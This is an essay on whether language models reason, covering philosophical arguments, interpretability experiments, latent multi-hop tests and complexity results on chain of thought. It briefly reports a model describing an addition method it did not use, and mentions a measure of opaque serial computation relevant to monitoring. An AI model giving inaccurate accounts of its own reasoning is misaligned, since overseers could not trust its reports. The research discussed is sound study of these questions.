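Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They focus on abduction, especially inference to the best explanation, which compares several explanations before accepting one. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might say the same after weighing the two possibilities. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model has only strung together sentences that are probable in texts about car trouble, and it ends with a conclusion because such texts usually do. They describe language models as having a stochastic core, governed by probabilities, and an "abductive appearance".

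Floridi and colleagues are right that the style of an answer is poor evidence of how the model produced it. They also claim to know that the underlying process isn't inference, but their reasons for this are weaker. Randomness can't rule inference out, because a forward pass gives the same probabilities every time for the same context, and greedy decoding then gives the same text. They maintain that the process is still "effectively" stochastic, since training starts from random weights and ends with weights that encode frequencies. But the origin of the weights doesn't show what the model does with them.

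Working with probabilities doesn't rule reasoning out either. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that some statistical programs effectively perform inference to the best explanation when they find the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. Such programs use Bayes' theorem, which says that the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that 10% of cars have a weak battery, which stops them from starting on 60% of cold mornings, and 20% have oil that is too thick, which stops them on 5%. Multiplying gives 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for the battery and 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the oil, so the battery is six times as likely to be the cause. A language model that has to continue "The most likely cause is the" could produce "battery" either by using a remembered phrase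 or by doing something equivalent to this comparison.

Floridi and colleagues also consider the objection that models sometimes outscore people on reasoning tests. They suggest that the models have seen many similar problems and learned the patterns. That may well be true of a particular test, but someone has to check whether it is. They also write that a language model "proves nothing". Models now write correct proofs, so this claim can only be about the process that produces them, and the dispute is over whether that process is reasoning.

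### Hammers, strings and logic gates

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for arguments that a system can't have some mental capacity because it can be described in less abstract terms, such as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. They accept such a conclusion only if the critic adds evidence that this kind of system can't carry out the process in question.

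Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, agrees, and adds that the "just linear algebra" objection undermines itself, since at a lower level a computer doesn't do linear algebra either: "it's really all just logic gates down there". He then tries to provide the missing evidence. He takes cognitive science to have shown that human language depends on structures such as trees and graphs, which can relate items in more complicated ways than the single order of a list. From the mathematics of the transformer, the arrangement of attention and feed-forward layers that most language models use, he argues that its activations support at best a list-like format. This is a legitimate way to argue from architecture, because it identifies something the system supposedly can't do. But Klein limits the argument to very simple models, takes his examples from OpenAI's first GPT, and says in a note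 on the draft that he isn't entirely happy with it. Even if he is right, it would follow that models process language differently from people. That would be stronger evidence against models making bare inferential transitions, which need sentence-like parts, than against their meeting Buckner's lower bound, which has no such requirement.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a debunking argument must offer an explanation that is better than the mental one and incompatible with it. They think such an argument can work against claims that a model is conscious. If a model says that it feels pain, its training on people's descriptions of pain plausibly explains the words, so we don't need to assume that it also feels pain.

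Next-token prediction and reasoning may not be competing explanations of a model's output. A model could predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing the conclusion, so training on next-token prediction includes many logic problems. But the model may not solve them by logic, since this sentence is famous enough to memorise. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a model may fail to learn reasoning from such examples. They claim only that the training task doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason.

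They also object that "it just predicts the next token" explains too little. The phrase fits any output, right or wrong, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do. Two hypotheses about how a model predicts the next token can lead to different expectations. If the model has a general procedure for modus ponens, it should cope with invented words, but if it matches familiar phrases, it should struggle with them.

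Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point by comparing models to people. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction, but this hardly describes what someone thinks during an algebra exam. The essay also holds that, at the level where a model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sensory input. That view of the brain is controversial, but the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it.

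### Squirgles and Burundi

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) is as wary as Højer of applying human terms to models. He says that someone who asks a model which country lies south of Rwanda is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The model may output "Burundi", but he denies that it believes this in the full sense, because it cannot check its words against the world or change its mind based on what it finds.

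He finds it "harder to settle" whether models can reason, because formal logic works the same way whatever its premises are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A model's lack of contact with the world therefore doesn't show that it can't deduce. The objection is stronger against inference to the best explanation, which draws on how things like batteries and cold weather behave. Floridi and colleagues stress that models know of such things only through text. Even so, a reader can work out who the murderer is in a detective novel from the text alone, using knowledge that may have come largely from books.

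Shanahan argues that people can trust a theorem prover because the causes and effects inside it mirror the logical steps of the problem. To trust a language model on its own in the same way, researchers would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism that does the same. In 2022 he thought that models appeared to reason by imitating well-formed arguments in their training text or their prompt, and he advised caution in using the word "reasoning".

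A model that imitates text by completing patterns could still be following a general rule. One of Shanahan's prompts pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then gives "crick, crack", which calls for "cruck". He calls this pattern completion and suggests that a large enough model can acquire a fairly general mechanism for it. A mechanism that turned i and a into u in any string of letters would be content-general in Shea's sense. But as Shanahan points out, nothing guarantees that the pattern a model completes will lead from true premises to a true conclusion.

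### Would a thinker have to be rational?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, but that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought. They conclude that it doesn't think. The argument is valid, because its premises imply that if ChatGPT thought, it would be both rational and not rational.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out Stoljar and Zhang's argument in *How LLMs Might Think* before replying to it. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns among words. The belief that "mortal" often follows "Socrates is" doesn't support the conclusion that Socrates is mortal, so the inference would be incorrect. To explain why a thinker has to be rational,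 they ask us to imagine someone who never responds correctly to the evidence. They say it would be better to assume that such an individual isn't a thinker at all.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that bad inferences are still inferences, and that making inferences is a way of thinking. A teacher who finds a mistaken inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. The main theories of inference agree, since Boghossian allows for bad reasoning and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for built-in fallacies. For Buckner's theory, Gottlieb and colleagues use his example of lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference. So an irrational model would still be a thinker. A rock is *arational* rather than irrational, because it makes no inferences,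 good or bad.

This shows that the idea of inference doesn't require most inferences to be correct. It is less effective against Stoljar and Zhang's case, in which every inference fails. The teacher has other evidence that the student can think, including the work the student got right. If something never got anything right, it is hard to see what would justify calling its outputs inferences.

Their other premise looks more vulnerable. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang concede that a model's conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences about tokens could then be correct, and the model could be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's own definition. They would need another reason to deny that it thinks, even if only about tokens. The premise also assumes that a system trained on words can represent only words. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*,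 reject inferring this from the training task, and think there is strong evidence that models represent the world.

### The case for association

Gottlieb and colleagues don't believe that models infer anything. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, but argue that any steps between those states are probably associative transitions.

Gottlieb and colleagues base this on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that reasons can change an inference but do little to an association. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel queasy at the smell even after learning that the cause was poison and not the fish. Associations can be weakened by extinction, which is repeatedly presenting one item without the other, or by counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to the association, as when a shock collar teaches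 a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a step is probably associative if these are the only ways to change it directly. They then go through four ways of changing what a language model does.

A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" predicts "furiously" after "sleep". If its developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it gradually stops making that prediction and may predict "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction.

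A model trained on a lot of internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question". If human raters give such replies low scores during fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model stops producing them. This is counterconditioning, because the low score works like the dog's shock.

A user can raise a model's temperature, which makes it more likely to choose less probable tokens. A model that always answers "France" when asked where Paris is will then give more varied answers. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain. Raising the temperature changes behaviour, but it doesn't target any particular step or show whether that step was an inference.

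Chatting with a model is the hard case, because a user can give it what look like reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, then asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9, which fits the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association.

Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless deny that chatting changes a model's steps rationally. The fact that Baltimore isn't in Texas is a reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, but the model can act on that reason only if it believes that Baltimore isn't in Texas. They argue that this holds whether the reason itself is a belief, a proposition or a fact, which philosophers dispute. They say a model's beliefs would be in its weights. Chatting doesn't change the weights, so it can't give the model a new belief, and therefore can't give it a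 reason to act on.

They also consider a less demanding idea, that a prompt might rationally change a model's steps by directing its attention. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it. To apply this to a model, we would already need to know whether it makes inferences.

### Do beliefs have to be in the weights?

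The argument about chatting depends on the claim that a model can't acquire a belief without a change in its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues support this claim by saying that beliefs are standing states, which people keep even when they aren't thinking about them. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. If a model has such beliefs, the weights are the natural place for them, since only the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

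But at the start of their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues count judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs. A judgement occurs at a particular moment. A person who hears that Baltimore isn't in Texas can use that immediately, whether or not she will remember it tomorrow. Some people with severe amnesia can follow an argument while they keep it in mind, though they soon forget it, and it would be odd to say they can't act on its premises in the meantime.

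A model's activations are the obvious place for states of this kind. Klein, who is skeptical that models think as people do, says that whatever a model represents about its current task must be in its activations, because the weights hold only what it learned in general. Whether any activations deserve to be called judgements is an open question, and the fact that the weights are frozen doesn't settle it.

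Because the weights are frozen, the effect is temporary. A user can tell a model that bananas in a certain story are red, and it may stop calling them yellow. In a new conversation without the story, it will call them yellow again. Gottlieb and colleagues find it "a bit forced" to speak of changing the model at all here. But a reason often affects a person in the same way, by adding a premise without changing how the person draws conclusions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this kind of change in a person as a sign of inference, without requiring the person's rules to change.

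Their classification of training is also open to doubt. Developers could continue training a model on a geography book that explains why Baltimore can't be the capital of Texas. On this account, this training would still be extinction, regardless of what the book said or how the model used it. The classification depends on how the algorithm adjusts the weights, but the same algorithm might strengthen either a simple link between two words or a general procedure for drawing conclusions.

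Gottlieb and colleagues say that, at best, chatting leaves us no better informed about what kind of minds models have. But their argument also depends on the premise that there is no rational way to change a model's steps, which remains unproven if nobody can tell whether chatting is one. Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from trying to classify chatting as rational or not. They could look for the activations that carry the information that Baltimore isn't in Texas, change them without changing the prompt or the weights, and see whether the model's conclusions about the capital also change.

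## What a single forward pass can do

In many experiments, researchers have changed a model's activations directly. They often make the model answer a question immediately, without writing intermediate steps, so everything that leads from the question to the first token of the answer happens in a single forward pass.

At its least impressive, a forward pass could just look up the answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that holds conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner say that language models aren't literally Blockheads, because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But models do memorise some passages word for word, so researchers have to check individual cases. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by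 working out the state first, or because Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text.

### Present or used

One way to look for an intermediate step is to train a probe, a small program that predicts a piece of information from the model's activations. If a probe can detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

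To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Another method, called activation patching or interchange intervention, uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Researchers run the model on both, copy selected activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the answer changes to the one that fits the second prompt, the copied activations carried information the model was using. If the answer doesn't change, the researchers may have copied the wrong activations, or the model may have another way to compute the same answer.

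### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes the sentence about Dallas. A single number in a model's activations is hard to interpret because it usually plays several unrelated roles. The researchers therefore built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced one another in the copy, then tested the resulting hypothesis on the original model.

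The tracing suggested two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then kept the Dallas prompt but replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

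A memorised link from Dallas straight to Austin can't explain that result, because it would not depend on which state was active in between. The tracing also found a direct link working alongside the two-step path. The two steps are themselves memorised facts, so a sceptic could describe the process as two lookups, the second using the result of the first. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the sceptic would be right unless a general rule connects the steps.

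Lindsey and colleagues found clearer signs of a general procedure when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the relation from opposite to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer, without changing the other two. When they inserted features for "hot" from an English prompt into a French one, the model produced the French opposite of "hot". Some of these interventions needed unnaturally strong activations, six times the usual level for the synonyms, so they may push the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

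The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer, going from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. Another computes the last digit, going from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

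When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, the second by imitating explanations in its training text. The mismatch shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong even when its answer is right. It doesn't show that the model failed to add, since people misreport their reasons too.

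The last-digit path relies on a memorised table, much as people memorise that 6 + 9 = 15. But the model also uses this table for many kinds of subject matter besides sums. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model was about to predict the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

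### Bags of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four other language models do arithmetic by examining neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward steps. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers (roughly 1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple heuristics, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. They found neither a general algorithm nor a store of memorised sums in the four models.

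When a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the answer is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more probable. If a second neuron did the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers between 140 and 165, only 158 would be made more probable by all three, so no single neuron has to find the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

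The method is closer to an algorithm than the name suggests. If the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku always came within four of the true sum, and the other path always gave the right last digit, combining them would be a correct, though unfamiliar, method of addition. It becomes unreliable when the estimate is too rough or a rule is missing.

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, shows a similar mixture. Researchers could read the state of each square from its activations, and when they edited that information, the model predicted moves that fitted the edited board. The model therefore uses a representation of a board that nobody showed it. But it seems to compute this representation with many local rules. One neuron responds if a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.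 It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes responds when it shouldn't, which later layers have to correct. The rule is content-specific in Shea's sense. The researchers could not rule out that the model also has a more compact algorithm.

A forward pass can contain more than narrow rules, even in board games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays chess, represents good future moves and, in certain positions, depends on those representations to choose its current move. Lindsey and colleagues found something comparable in verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers activated features for a different final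 word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

### Following variables

If a program sets b = 8, then q = b, then z = q, finding the value of z means tracing z to q, q to b and b to 8. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small 12-layer transformer only on programs of this kind. Each program had 17 lines, with up to four links between the variable in question and its value, along with irrelevant assignments. After training, the model answered correctly on more than 99.9% of programs it had not seen.

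The model learned in three stages. At first it answered with digits roughly at random and was right about 12% of the time. Then it mostly picked a digit from the first or second line, where the longer chains tended to begin, and its accuracy reached 56%. In the third stage it learned to follow the chain.

To see how the model did this, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different starting digit and patched activations from one run into the other. Through successive layers, the digit moved along the chain from the "8" in the first assignment to the "b" in the second and then the "q" in the third. It was moved by attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step that copy information between tokens. One head took part in both the second and third links, which suggests that the model reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each position in the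 chain.

The model also kept names and values in different parts of its activations. Swapping only the part for values changed the output as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87%. A mechanism that treats any letter as a name and any digit as its value is content-general within this small setting.

However, the model still usually used its earlier shortcut of taking the answer from the first line when it was there, and it used the general mechanism only when the shortcut would have failed. In chains with four links, the patching traced the digit only partway, so the explanation is incomplete. The test programs also used the same letters, digits and lengths as the training programs. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to follow variables without a built-in mechanism for doing so, but not whether a chatbot trained on ordinary text has learned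 this.

### A syllogism and what gets in its way

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for a logical mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model trained on ordinary text. The mechanism would be a circuit, a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. They gave the model arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and compared the probabilities of C, the right answer, and B.

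The circuit Kim and colleagues found corrects an error. Early on, the model tends towards B, because "all A are" was followed by B in the first premise. Some attention heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and another then lowers the probability of B. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction. Performance fell when they disabled the circuit by replacing its heads' outputs with averages. The circuit alone matched the full model when they disabled all the other heads. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "each" in place of "all".

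With real words, the results depended on what the words meant. The circuit on its own did well on true premises, such as that all men are humans and all humans are mortal. It could not restore the model's performance on false ones, such as that all pilots are people and all people are blond. Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, which should not affect the preference for "blond" over "people". The change made almost no difference on average with letters, but with words it noticeably reduced the preference for the right answer, though the effect varied a lot. They conclude that other heads bring in knowledge of the world and interfere with the circuit.

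GPT-2 Medium was not good at the task. It preferred C to B in 67% of arguments of this form, where chance is 50%, and it reached 60% on only 4 of the 15 valid forms that the researchers tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and larger model, was right on all the arguments with letters and 90% of those with false premises, so the conflict with world knowledge need not reduce accuracy so much. The researchers tested only valid forms, which leaves open how the circuit handles invalid ones. If it merely suppresses the repeated term, it might also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. According to *A Implies B* (2024), which studies circuits for another kind of logic, most earlier work of this sort either gave partial evidence or was limited to small models.

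### Which criteria this evidence concerns

These experiments are the most directly relevant to Shea's distinction because they show whether a model uses one procedure for different inputs. The results vary between tasks and even within a task. The variable-tracking model, for example, uses a shortcut for some programs and a general mechanism for others. This makes it hard to say whether a whole model computes in a content-general way.

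Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions require more. Separate representations of names and values are a step towards the sentence-like parts they need, but a pair such as "b, 8" has much less structure than "if it rained, the streets are wet". The syllogism circuit does respond to the arrangement of the terms, and its inferences need not be logically valid to qualify. But it has trouble with false premises, and it is unclear whether interference from beliefs counts as the kind of lower-level failure that they excuse. If this interference disqualified the model, it might also disqualify people, who show a similar bias.

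A bag of heuristics could still meet Buckner's lower bound, which allows rules of thumb. Whether it does depends on how well the rules carry over to new situations, and the rule in a neuron tied to three squares of an Othello board carries over badly.

These studies don't test Boghossian's taking condition. Replacing Texas with California changes what the model draws on, but nobody looked for a state that represents Texas as *supporting* the answer, or checked whether the answer depends on such a state. A single forward pass can't make commitments in Brandom's sense, because it can't defend or withdraw anything.

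### How many steps fit in one pass

Tests of a model's answers can show how far it gets without writing out intermediate steps, provided that they exclude shortcuts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear together in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore left out questions where the starting point and the answer might have appeared together in training.

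*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test in which the researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed to combine two invented facts. If they had a procedure for combining any two facts they could recall, they should have succeeded at both. The result suggests success depends on how a model has stored the facts.

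Newer models do better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions whose steps are unlikely to appear together in any text, and required an immediate answer. One question was to name the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

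| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini 3 Pro got the question about Pushkin right, but failed one of the same form that used nickel's atomic number instead of his age. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's chain of thought directly, so he marked any answer that came with one as wrong. He sees a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. Stronger models released since then may score higher, though Claude Opus 4 did better on this test than its successor, Opus 4.5.

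The number of sequential steps matters more than the number of facts. Opus 4.5 was right all 128 times when Greenblatt asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). It was wrong all 128 times when he asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Both questions require recalling two facts, which a model can do at the same time, and adding them. The second also requires finding the element with that atomic number, which can't begin until the sum is ready.

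Such steps are scarce because of the architecture. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer. Since a model has a fixed number of layers, it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in a row, however hard the question is. It can save layers by doing independent work in parallel. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds instead of seven. But a long enough chain of dependent steps still needs more layers than the model has.

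If the weights that supply a fact are in an early layer, the model also can't use them for a step that only becomes possible in a later one. This may partly explain why models combine facts so unevenly. When Greenblatt put the relevant facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-step question and over 75% of the four-step ones. With the tables, it only had to match entries in the text, which attention can do in many layers.

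Models also do better when given meaningless extra text. When a count from 1 to 300 followed the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers, so the longest possible sequence of dependent steps stays the same.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure this limit, based on a definition by Brown-Cohen and co-workers at Google DeepMind. The measure is the length of the longest path in a computation with nothing along it that people can interpret, such as written text. In an ordinary transformer, the path ends when the model outputs a token. If that token records an intermediate result, the next forward pass can use all its layers to build on that result.

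## What intermediate tokens add to the computation

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved which problems a transformer with suitable weights can solve, depending on how many tokens it produces between the question and the answer. Their proofs treat these tokens as a place to store results that the model can build on, so the tokens don't have to make sense to a reader.

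### Following five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists a series of swaps and asks for the final order. The first four swaps might go like this:

| Swap these positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| First and second | B A C D E |
| Second and fifth | B E C D A |
| First and third | C E B D A |
| Third and fourth | C E D B A |

A model that has to answer immediately could work down this table at one swap per layer, but GPT-3, with 96 layers, would run out of layers after 96 swaps. It could get further by combining swaps in parallel. Together, the first two swaps move whichever cup is in first place to fifth, the one in second to first and the one in fifth to second. The model can work out the joint effect of the third and fourth swaps at the same time, then combine the two results. Repeating this pairing until one result remains takes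 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but for any given model, some lists are still too long for this method.

A model that writes down the order after each swap avoids the problem. At each step it needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, so the thousandth step needs no more layers than the first.

The model must still find the right swap. After writing 499 orders, it needs swap number 500, but attention counts poorly because it takes averages. These give the model fractions such as 3/7 and 1/7, whose denominators depend on how much text there is. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer that rescales a list of numbers. Rescaling (3/7, 1/7) or (3/9, 1/9) gives the same result as rescaling (3, 1), so the model can recognise both as a 3 and match each step to its swap.

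### From no tokens to polynomially many

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal's results involve four main classes, and each contains the ones listed before it:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow polynomially (like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ), and a gate can test whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.
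- NC¹ contains the problems that a circuit can solve if its depth may grow in proportion to log n, even though each gate takes at most two inputs.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Like a TC⁰ circuit, a forward pass adds up weighted numbers in a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about such transformers support the same conclusion.

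The five-cup problem is in NC¹, and in the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in that class. With four cups or fewer, the problem is in TC⁰.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | The five cups, and anything else that a device with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once; nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
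| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

The result for about n tokens generalises the method for the cups. The 120 possible orders of the cups are the states of a simple device, and the model writes down the new state after each item of the input.

For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. To read a square of the tape, the model looks up the most recent token that records a change to that square. Imitating n² steps therefore takes about n² tokens, which is enough to find out whether a series of one-way flights connects two airports. An ordinary computer can also imitate, in polynomial time, a transformer that produces only polynomially many tokens, so such a transformer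 can't solve anything outside P.

A very short chain adds little. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a chain of about log n tokens doesn't take the computation beyond TC⁰. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the chain consists of ten zeros and ones, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all at the same time and use the one in which every step is correct. With a chain of 1,000 zeros and ones, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to check this way.

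### Conjectures and idealised models

The proof that one forward pass isn't enough for the cups depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still treated it as a conjecture in October 2026. The theoretical computer science results that OpenAI released that month, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), don't include a proof either. In November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be the same, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would no longer hold. A transformer still might not be able to track the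 cups in one pass, because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what it can do.

The theorems are also about inputs of unlimited length. If the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. But twenty rounds of combining are enough for a million swaps, and large models have many more than twenty layers, so the theorems don't show that a current model can't follow the cups through a list that fits in its context.

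Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is somewhat idealised. The precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. To prove what a chain makes possible, they also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best matches, that a token can't attend to itself, and that layer normalisation is slightly more flexible than usual. Their limits on what a transformer can do hold without these three assumptions. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and co-workers reached a similar conclusion about chains of thought for models whose numbers have fixed precision. They proved that, with a chain, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise require more layers as the problem grew.

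The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single pass with the performance of small transformers and large language models. No theory accounted for all the results, and predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. One task was parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. This is equivalent to tracking two cups, where each 1 means swapping them and each 0 means leaving them alone. Parity is in TC⁰, but the small transformers couldn't learn even the examples they were trained on.

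### Dots in place of steps

When a model writes "C E D B A", the next pass gets a result that the previous pass worked out. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so the model could use an arbitrary word for each, such as "Tuesday" for this one and "marmalade" for another, and the method would work just as well. William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." But the cup task does require the tokens to differ according to what the model has worked out.

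For some problems even this is unnecessary. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the whole chain of thought with a row of dots. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

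They trained a small transformer from scratch, with four layers and 34 million weights, on 10 million such problems. With six items of three digits each, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve items, its accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without them, close to chance. The version without dots did worse even though it made five times as many passes through the training data.

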